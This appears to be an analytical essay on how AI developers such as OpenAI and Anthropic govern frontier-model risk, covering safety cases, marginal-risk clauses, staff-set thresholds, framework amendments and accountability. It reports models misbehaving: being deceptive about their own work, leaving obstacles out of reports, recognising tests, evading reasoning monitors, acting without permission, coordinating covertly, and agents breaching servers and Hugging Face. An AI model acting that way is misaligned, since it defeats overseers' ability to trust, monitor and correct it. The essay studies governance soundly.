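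Restricted access lets a company offer a dangerous capability to only some outsiders. OpenAI decided to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools when it rated the model Critical in September. Its Daybreak programme offers stronger cyber capabilities to vetted defenders and researchers, and Rosalind does the same for the life sciences. Restricted access suits cybersecurity because defenders need much the same skill as attackers to find flaws, so a complete ban would also leave defenders without the tool.

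For a general release, OpenAI runs additional safety evaluations and publishes the results in a system card. Outside organisations also test its most capable models. After release, AI agents and human reviewers search for misuse across several accounts, which can reveal an attacker who has split a project into harmless-looking requests.

A developer may also withhold a model that hasn't crossed a new capability threshold. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave two reasons. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. According to the report,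 researchers raised these concerns during internal testing, and the company made the decision. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

The decision on the next release involved a lot of judgement. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI still released it, so staff evidently distinguished between a model that was too dishonest and one that was slightly worse in some respects, but the limit they used is not clear from these descriptions.

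A model that recognises a test can behave better or worse than it would in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use. Such a score can therefore help staff compare GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, but they cannot rely on it to estimate how often either would misbehave.

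### Safety cases

A safety case brings this evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), "safe enough" means that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk. A company therefore still needs some idea of what risk it will accept. Researchers at Anthropic think a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. They add that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

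The structure makes it possible to find the weak part of an argument. Apollo Research is examining four claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training did not reward the models for working against the company.
- Strong tests do not cause them to do so.
- They have not tried to do so during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind any such attempt.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about monitors, because a lack of recorded attempts is weak evidence that none occurred if monitors cannot detect them. GPT-6.2 Astra's improved ability to evade some monitoring would therefore weaken both claims, even if no attempts were recorded during its use.

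OpenAI began to apply the method to training after the September breach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Under the guidelines, developers should show how they will discourage misbehaviour in training, contain the model and monitor it. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

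Several senior managers must accept the case, and each should have a veto. They include the head or vice-president of research responsible, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This check is stronger than the one on releases, because under the guidelines a head of safety could stop a training run alone, whereas the Safety Advisory Group can only advise the chief executive against a release. But everyone with a veto works for the company, and at least one is responsible for the research that a veto would delay.

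Control Room helps enforce the requirement, since OpenAI requires research jobs that run AI agents to have an approved safety case. Outside assessors can also test the claims, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI describes the assessors' work as complementing its safety cases, so its own managers still decide whether to accept one.

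### Marginal risk and rivals' releases

A company that judges a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, can justify a weaker limit when a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with fewer protections.

The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to do this if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then meet three conditions:

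- It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that a rival's release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Suppose a competitor already offers a model as capable as Larch, with a filter that stops 90 per cent of attempts to get weapons advice. Withholding Larch would achieve little, because attackers could use the competitor's model and succeed about as often. Researchers would also lose a useful tool, and customers might move to the less careful company.

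This defence holds only if attackers can get the rival's model, afford it and obtain the same help from it. Even then, a second model gives them another set of safeguards to try to bypass, and a trick that fails on one model may work on the other. Withholding Larch until software companies have repaired the flaws it can find might also prevent some attacks, unless the rival's model would find the same flaws first.

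A developer could relax its safeguards considerably and still meet the condition that it stay more protective than its competitor. If Larch's filter had been stopping 99 per cent of attempts, its developer could lower this to 91 per cent, letting through nine times as many, and still meet that condition. The public would then depend on the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI itself assesses and which does not define "meaningfully".

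Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe from AI misuse is 0.1 per cent, and developers regard any increase of up to a tenth of the existing risk as too small to matter. Eight of them release models or relax their safeguards in turn, each adding exactly a tenth:

| Decision | Yearly risk before | Added | Yearly risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100% | 0.010 | 0.110% |
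| 2 | 0.110% | 0.011 | 0.121% |
| 3 | 0.121% | 0.012 | 0.133% |
| 4 | 0.133% | 0.013 | 0.146% |
| 5 | 0.146% | 0.015 | 0.161% |
| 6 | 0.161% | 0.016 | 0.177% |
| 7 | 0.177% | 0.018 | 0.195% |
| 8 | 0.195% | 0.019 | 0.214% |

Every decision passes, yet the total risk more than doubles, and after 25 such decisions it would be more than ten times the original level. The permitted addition grows because each developer treats the risk created by the others as part of the background. If the developers had instead agreed to keep the total below 0.15 per cent, the fifth decision would have failed.

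A fixed starting point would help prevent this. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools, but its clause on rivals specifies no baseline year. The company also considers rivals' models in its ordinary assessment of whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require it to acknowledge this publicly. Staff could therefore give weight to a competitor's release without invoking the clause. Anthropic has a stronger procedural check because its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on low marginal risk.

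OpenAI's pauses show that a company can accept limits before its rivals do. OpenAI says it stopped work in September, to its competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, InfoCom reports. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident. Restraint by one company may make restraint easier for another. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi argued that Anthropic, which then had the stronger model, was in a position to hold back its own next large release.

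Such restraint is hard to sustain if the company keeps losing customers. Anews reports that OpenAI cited the cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without falling behind. Common standards could also limit the total risk, which no company can do by assessing only the risk its own model adds.

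## When a staff decision becomes standing policy

A limit that staff choose for one release often carries over to the next. Suppose the imaginary model Larch went out with a filter that stops 99 of every 100 expert attempts to extract weapons advice. A year later the same team prepares Larch 2. Nobody has told them to keep the figure, but they already have tests and a finished report built around it, so they use it again. The figure has become a de facto policy if it meets three conditions:

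- Later decisions reuse it.
- Anyone who departs from it has to justify doing so.
- Nobody with authority to make policy has adopted it as a general rule.

If the team could switch to 95 in 100 without explaining why, its current figure would be only a habit. The executives who approved Larch's release did not make that figure official policy, because they were deciding about one model. They would make it policy by announcing that every later model must meet the same standard.

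Companies differ in who can make policy. If OpenAI's chief executive redefined a capability threshold, the change would be official policy, because the chief executive decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework. At Anthropic, the same change would be de facto policy until the directors approved it.

Where Anthropic's 2025 policy was "unintentionally ambiguous", staff followed the judgement of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company aimed to clarify the text in its next update. The directors had agreed to let these two people interpret the policy, but had not approved any particular interpretation. Between October 2024 and February 2026, updates came anywhere from six weeks to more than nine months apart, so an interpretation could apply to several releases before a director voted on it.

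This period ends when the company formally amends its policy. Staff may have made the choice long before, and directors may approve it with little thought, but the choice now has a date, a written text and someone accountable for it. A company can properly adopt a policy even if staff originally chose its content because of a deadline.

Reusing a standard for a new model can also change how much harm it permits. Suppose the team requires Larch's filter to stop 99 in 100 attempts to get weapons advice. People make 500 attempts a year, so five get past. The team keeps the same standard for Larch 2, which is more popular and attracts 5,000 attempts, so 50 get past. If Larch 2's advice is also twice as likely to lead to a working weapon, the expected number of weapons is 20 times higher.

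### Lipsky and Vaughan

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, studies police officers, teachers, welfare workers and other officials who deal directly with the public. It argues that their everyday decisions add up to the policy that citizens actually receive. These officials have too many cases, too little time and vague or conflicting goals, and their managers can't easily monitor them or measure their performance. They cope by developing routines, such as sorting people into simple categories, rationing their attention and favouring cases likely to turn out well. So even when a legislature promises each family individual help, the family gets what the caseworker's routine allows.

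A safety team also has vague goals, short deadlines and results that are hard to check. Lipsky's theory predicts that the team will favour tests it can finish before the release, reuse old reports and put doubtful cases in the category that requires less work. The standard the team applies would then change with its workload, even if the written thresholds stayed the same.

Lipsky's theory fits the small choices staff make while running a test or writing a report better than it fits the final decision to release. It describes workers such as police officers, who make thousands of decisions out of a supervisor's sight, whereas executives review the few large release decisions a developer makes.

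In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA, after years of careful review, launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. A rubber O-ring sealing a joint in one of the booster rockets failed, and seven people died. By design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but engineers had found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, ran tests and concluded that a ring could lose more material than the damaged one had and still seal the joint. NASA accepted the risk and kept flying.

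As later flights brought more damage, engineers and managers each time recognised a sign of danger, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched again. They came to expect damage that had once violated the design. On the evening before the last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. They had to argue against years of analysis they had helped to write, and their managers overruled them.

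Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, and rejected the explanation that they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. They worked in an organisation where everyone took production pressure for granted and reports lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy.

Vaughan's theory predicts that once an AI safety team accepts an unexpected result, it will compare the next one with that result instead of with the original standard. Each step will pass review. Anyone who objects late will need stronger evidence than the people who accepted the earlier steps needed.

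If Lipsky is right, more staff or a slower release schedule should bring practice back towards the written policy. Vaughan's theory implies that extra staff would learn the same idea of what is normal, so, to reverse the drift, the company would need someone who had not taken part in the earlier decisions.

The events before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face partly fit Vaughan's account. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May, and a team noticed this but did not understand its significance. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Staff let the testing continue after each warning sign. But NASA's engineers studied the damage and formally accepted it, while OpenAI's staff seem to have seen parts of a problem without connecting them. That looks more like information failing to reach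 the right people, which Vaughan also describes, than a danger everyone had come to see as normal.

### How a choice carries over

Staff decisions become standing policy most directly through safeguards reports. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reviews a deployment only if it might reach a threshold "whose corresponding risks are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report". A report that executives accepted for one model can therefore exempt a later model from review, and the residual risk they accepted can also go unreviewed.

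Reusing an earlier report saves work when little has changed. A new review is necessary if the old report no longer reasonably applies, but someone has to notice that first. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a firmer check, requiring the company to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has staff record why a model's risk is acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. If Larch's report had listed a tenfold rise in attempts as one of those conditions, the team preparing Larch 2 would have known when to reconsider the 99.

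Test software can preserve a choice in the same way. If an engineer has written Larch's indicative score of 70 per cent into the code, the software will apply it to every later model by default. Anyone who changes it will have to explain why the new results are not directly comparable with the old ones.

Staff can also remove a requirement by how they design a test. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that staff had not explicitly designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin in its first policy, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company then dropped the fixed margin, which the test designers had already stopped applying in that area, because it did not think the science could support one.

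A public promise is harder to abandon quietly than a private one. Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, which went beyond its policy at the time. The company has not said whether its directors approved the promise, so the promise may have been a de facto policy until February 2026, when Anthropic added broader Risk Reports to the policy itself.

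Rivals also copy one another. OpenAI acknowledges that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Anthropic notes that other companies have built filters against biological weapons similar to its own. GovAI explains that since February 2026 Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections when it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable. This means that staff decisions at one company can now create work for staff at another.

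A law such as California's can turn guidance that employees wrote for themselves into a legal duty. This gives developers a reason to choose carefully which document they make enforceable.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as the framework that California law requires. Not For Private Gain argues that breaching it exposes the company to penalties. According to OpenAI, the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. The two documents differ in several ways:

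| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the gravest risks | Compliance with California law and the EU code of practice |
| Internal use | Covers major new agents even if only employees use them | Mainly covers released models, and internal use in some cases where a model might get around oversight |
| Lowest harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
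| Manipulation | Not covered | Covered, but without defined tiers |
| A model at the highest level | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release while the risk exceeds acceptable levels, but no explicit duty to halt development |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" arrange it if it judges this warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Approves threat models and judges capabilities and safeguards | Gives recommendations that inform the written justification |
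| Changes | The chief executive or a delegate decides | The legal department runs the process, directors oversee material changes, and OpenAI publishes the reasons within 30 days |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down" version of the older one. This is fair on internal use and the duty to halt development, which are important protections against a model that misbehaves before release. But the newer framework covers smaller disasters and manipulation, and OpenAI says in it that the company estimates both the probability and the severity of most of the risks. The frameworks also differ less on outside testing than they first appear to, because under both OpenAI decides whether a model needs it.

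The choice of document affects what outsiders can enforce. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics accused OpenAI of breaking a Preparedness Framework rule on safeguards before large-scale internal use. The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent rule, so critics might find it harder to bring a similar complaint about a newer model.

In that dispute, OpenAI took its condition about long-range autonomy from the column of the framework that describes the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. Version 2 has no general rule on who settles such ambiguities. OpenAI's interpretation could become policy in practice if staff apply it to later models before the company revises the text.

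Anthropic also keeps a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for its legal duties. If other developers do the same, laws meant to make voluntary promises binding could encourage companies to put their more ambitious promises outside their legal compliance documents.

### Anthropic's amendments

In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It used the extra time to improve how staff drew out the model's abilities. The company then lengthened the interval between tests to six months, saying the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

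One late round of tests is not a de facto policy, and the directors had to approve the new interval. The change still fits Lipsky's theory, because work pressure led to the rule change. It fits Vaughan's less well, because Anthropic reported the lapse publicly and did not let late tests become normal.

A three-day delay can't by itself justify adding three months between full assessments, so the case for the change depends on whether the tests improved. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but its account of the change includes no comparison of tests done at the two intervals. With the longer interval, more improvements made after training can build up between full assessments. Staff must still test after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so a much larger model would be tested sooner.

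According to the same review, staff had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy before anyone amended it. Anthropic believed the new tasks better measured whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It acknowledged that the old wording could be read as requiring a policy change before staff used a new test.

This is the closest of Anthropic's cases to a de facto policy, since staff relied on a test that was not in the written policy. It is doubtful that it fully qualifies, because the amendment came before staff had used the test for many decisions.

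The amendment went well beyond the disputed test. Staff no longer had to use tests specified in advance, and directors no longer had to approve tests beforehand. Anthropic reasoned that its most accurate tests changed too often for these requirements, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too strict. The amendment also turned the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint. A model that reached it would prompt further testing and faster preparation but no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards.

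These are good reasons to let specialists choose the tests. But a question about one substitution ended with staff free to make any substitution, and directors could no longer object before a new test affected a decision. The directors could have kept some control by requiring staff to report each change and run the old test alongside the new one for a time.

Anthropic's change to its security standard on 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, is easier to classify. In a footnote, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard covers. The term includes anyone with lasting access to the systems that process a model's weights, and anyone who can request temporary access. Anthropic still promised controls against employees without such access.

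Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared trick for bypassing the model's safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. For models that automate AI research, it was more concerned about sabotage by the model itself.

The argument about numbers is weak because one employee could steal the weights and publish them, giving everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic may still be right that a bypass is more likely. Its rules required the directors to approve the amendment, so the change was official policy, and neither theory explains it especially well. The timing makes it reasonable to ask whether the company changed the standard because it could not meet the old one in time, but timing alone doesn't answer that.

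### OpenAI's unwritten rules

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework has no rule for what the Safety Advisory Group should do if the evidence on a threshold remains inconclusive. OpenAI developed its approach case by case, treating ChatGPT agent, GPT-5's reasoning model and GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definite proof that they had reached that threshold.

By the third of these decisions, the "cannot rule out" practice was close to a de facto policy. Staff had reused it, and critics expected OpenAI to explain why it instead demanded positive evidence of autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The chief executive or a delegate could have adopted the practice as a general rule, but OpenAI has not published any such decision from that period.

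OpenAI then described the practice in the Frontier Governance Framework, but only in the past tense and as an example of a safety margin, so it could stop following the practice without clearly contradicting the document. Anthropic's 2025 policy was more binding because it committed the company to act this way in future.

In August 2026, OpenAI nevertheless applied the practice to Astra at the Critical level. Vaughan's theory concerns precedents that make people tolerate more danger, but a precedent can also make them more careful. OpenAI had taken precautions under uncertainty for less capable models, so it would have struggled to explain taking none for Astra.

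A larger gap became clear when OpenAI built Astra, a Critical model, before updating the framework with safeguards for such models. In April 2025, ailabwatch had noted that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to them.

OpenAI wrote the missing requirements during the summer of 2026, outside the framework. According to its 18 August account, they included stronger isolation for model-written code, and network controls designed so that a single breach would not open a route to the internet. Staff also had to monitor Astra whenever it was used with tools. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra as Critical.

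The framework doesn't specify where OpenAI must set out its safeguards for Critical models, so the company could argue that its August requirements satisfied the condition for continuing. But that reading defeats much of the purpose of setting standards early. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI revised its rules in response to a serious incident instead of before one.

OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework, which it would update later to bring the new safeguards together. Acting first makes sense in an emergency, because waiting for an approved text might have left the research systems exposed for longer. But whoever writes the new framework will start from the measures under which OpenAI released Astra, and will be reluctant to adopt a standard that Astra would have failed.

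The August measures already govern other work. OpenAI requires the new monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. By November, OpenAI had extended monitoring to every internal deployment that uses tools. A team that wanted weaker protections for another Critical model would have to explain why. The measures are de facto policy unless the chief executive has formally adopted them as general rules. That is possible, since OpenAI announced them as company requirements.

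### When written commitments give way

A written commitment can be dropped sooner than an unwritten routine. On 31 March 2025, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to define the tests for each safety level in advance, less than two months before it first activated ASL-3. It had found that dangerous capabilities did not fall naturally into levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

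The most disputed reversal came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It gave three main reasons:

- Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. Even a large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that stronger models had arrived by the time they ended.
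- Governments had moved slowly, and US federal policy had shifted towards competition and economic growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for later levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report which concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Semafor quoted a board member who wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". According to GovAI, Anthropic also argued that the old rules discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force a costly pause.

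Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI replied that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argued that a real pause would have shown other companies and governments that the danger was serious, whereas a report admitting to high risk would attract less attention. They also worried that rivals would weaken their own promises, and thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believed that no company could solve the problem alone. They said it could also have made more firm commitments, such as requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

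Williams and Freund were less troubled by the loss of Anthropic's pledge than some other critics because it had never been absolute. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to cover any developer that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was firmer than this. Williams and Freund concluded that abandoning the pledge openly was better than keeping it and then relying on the exception.

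The paper's conclusion is reasonable if Anthropic would never have paused, but its argument about incentives applies to any threshold with expensive consequences. A company can keep those consequences and still weaken its incentive to avoid an unwelcome finding by having someone else make the finding. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but that leaves the choice with the company each time.

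The same rewrite replaced Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research with a higher one. Staff had been finding it hard to rule out that models had reached the old threshold, and the change came two weeks after Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below it. Anthropic was no longer committed to writing a formal case about misaligned goals when a model reached the old threshold. Anthropic gave ambiguity about thresholds as a general reason for the rewrite, but the dates don't prove that the difficult judgement about Opus 4.6 caused this change.

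Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections that its staff were already operating. It gave up promises about later levels, whose safeguards it had not yet built and expected to cost far more. This suggests that a protection is less likely to be repealed once staff have built it and customers have adjusted to it, although one company's experience can't establish a general rule.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, even though it had been an established part of the framework since *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which the company called a "living document". OpenAI's leaders could therefore end a formal practice as well as an untested promise.

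OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. It said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence campaigns. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

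thezvi answered with OpenAI's own earlier definition of Critical, which described a model persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. A model with that power could plausibly contribute to severe harm, so the objection is a strong one against excluding the whole area. It has less force against OpenAI's point about everyday influence campaigns, which investigators can often detect only after release. OpenAI could have kept a threshold for the extreme ability and handled ordinary misuse through its other rules.

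The same revision removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which staff had already stopped needing. OpenAI wrote that the levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. Manipulation now appears in the Frontier Governance Framework, but staff still have no written threshold for when a model is too persuasive.

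## Who is accountable for a choice leadership did not direct

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences for it. It is clear who must explain an order that a chief executive signed, but if an engineer picks a risk threshold and a later team reuses it without discussion, there may be nobody who thinks the decision was theirs.

### Five kinds of responsibility

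A person can be responsible for a decision in several ways. Take the release of the imaginary model Larch, whose filter stops 99 of every 100 expert attempts to get weapons advice:

| Kind of responsibility | Who has it at Larch's release | What they should be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | The analyst who tests the filter and proposes the figure of 99 | Whether the tests were sound |
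| Owning the risk | The head of biosecurity, who manages the danger of weapons misuse for as long as Larch is in use | Whether the danger grew after release, and what she did about it |
| Approving the decision | The chief executive, who accepts the residual risk | Why the benefits justified it |
| Overseeing the decision | The directors' safety committee | Whether it asked the right questions and acted on the answers |
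| Legal liability | The company, which would pay any fine or damages | Whether it broke the law |

People can easily confuse owning a risk with approving a decision. The chief executive approves Larch on a particular day. If attempts to misuse it rise tenfold over the next six months, he has no reason to reconsider the approval unless the head of biosecurity tells him about the increase.

All five places can also be empty, or nearly so. Suppose the team preparing Larch 2 reuses the old filter and the old safeguards report. The analyst has left, and management has divided the head of biosecurity's job among three product teams, each of which assumes another is responsible for the weapons risk. Because the old report seems to cover the new model, nobody asks the chief executive for a decision or sends papers to the directors. If someone then uses Larch 2 to make a weapon, everyone still at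 the company can truthfully say they never chose the model's standard. A court might hold the company liable, but a fine would not show whose judgement had failed.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to an outcome, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. One approach is to hold staff and leaders accountable for different things. Staff can answer for the choice itself, given what they knew and how much time they had. Leaders who never heard of the choice can answer for who was allowed to make it, what information had to reach them and how much pressure staff were under. Not knowing about the choice excuses leaders only if they had made a reasonable effort to be told.

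### What developers' frameworks assign

Developers' own documents leave several of these places blank. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, the paper gives a score, quotes the relevant text and explains the reasoning, so a company that disagrees can see which sentence is in dispute.

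Anthropic scored highest overall at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8, with a median of 18. The median governance score was 20 per cent, but a company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 75, the widest gap of the four areas. Most companies could therefore assign responsibility much more clearly by copying their competitors, without waiting for better science.

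The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent because it documents a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role without describing it fully. Several companies have management committees, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but a committee that recommends a decision is not a risk owner, because no single member has to manage the risk afterwards.

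Rules on whether to go ahead were also weak. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and the researchers found it unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The researchers graded documents, and they acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice. They also acknowledge that they graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. A company would score zero if it had an excellent risk owner but never documented the role, and would score well if it described the role thoroughly but everybody ignored the officer. The researchers took their standard from Campos and colleagues' risk management framework, and two of that framework's creators, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, worked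 on the grading. The scores therefore measure how far each company is from one group's idea of good practice. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring companies to fill every role. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assign responsibility for systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. They can meet this commitment by having a board committee or another independent body oversee the risk, and by making the executives whose work creates it, such as the head of research, responsible for managing it. A different executive, who runs neither research nor products, supports and monitors those executives. Someone else, such as an internal auditor, checks that the arrangement works.

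It makes sense for the head of research to own the risk because she can change an experiment that looks dangerous. But she also wants the experiment to succeed and may judge it too kindly, which is a good reason for someone else to monitor the risk. The code does not require the board to decide how much risk is acceptable. The rules may also not cover models that a company never sells. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that European rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames for most of the attack.

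California's Senate Bill 53 does cover internal use. It requires large developers to describe the governance practices that ensure they follow their own frameworks, but lets them choose those practices. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, which the company pays, not the analyst or the directors. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If Larch's filter fell below its promised standard for a month and let 50 attempts through, the company might have committed one violation or 50. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at more than $40 billion a year, so $1 million is at most about 13 minutes' revenue.

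Individual directors and officers face a different set of duties under the law of Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated. Three cases matter most:

- *Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company that had made illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. Under later decisions, directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to create a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore what it tells them.
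- *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular way of hearing about the subject. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to the business.
- *McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty to officers. Shareholders accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must gather information within their own area and act on serious warnings or pass them upwards.

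Safety is surely as central to an AI developer that thinks its products could help cause mass deaths as clean equipment is to an ice cream maker, so the developer's board would be unwise to have no regular way of hearing about it. Under *McDonald's*, a head of safety who knowingly kept a serious warning from the directors could also be personally liable. The on-call engineer who first saw the warning probably could not be, because she is not an officer.

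These duties are hard to enforce. Shareholders must show bad faith, so a careless or mistaken decision is not enough. They sue on the company's behalf, so any money they win goes to the company, not to the people its product harmed. Courts have mostly applied these duties to breaches of law and have been reluctant to extend them to ordinary business risks. Senate Bill 53 may make that distinction matter less for AI companies, because a developer that breaks its own framework can now be breaking the law.

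None of these rules requires a board to set a risk threshold. Directors can comply with all of them while staff choose every threshold, as long as they oversee the process and respond to the problems they hear about. Much therefore depends on whether warnings reach the directors.

### The decisions before the Hugging Face attack

No known instruction from the board covered the staff decisions that preceded the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, so they show what happens to accountability when directors have not decided in advance. OpenAI set out the sequence in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026):

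| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The team's observation led to no recorded halt |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and found agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
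| 5–6 July | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal server | Staff took the server offline, rebuilt it, closed the routes they had found and warned the software's supplier |
| 7 July | The rebuilt server was running | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a security incident the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
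| 20 July | Evidence linked OpenAI's agents to the incident | OpenAI told Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

The advice of 27 June is more defensible than it looks in hindsight. The test required models to hack, so some suspicious activity was normal, and the activity responders had traced was inside OpenAI's own network. But agents that were supposed to work separately were exchanging messages and using a shared server to move around the network, which went well beyond solving the puzzles.

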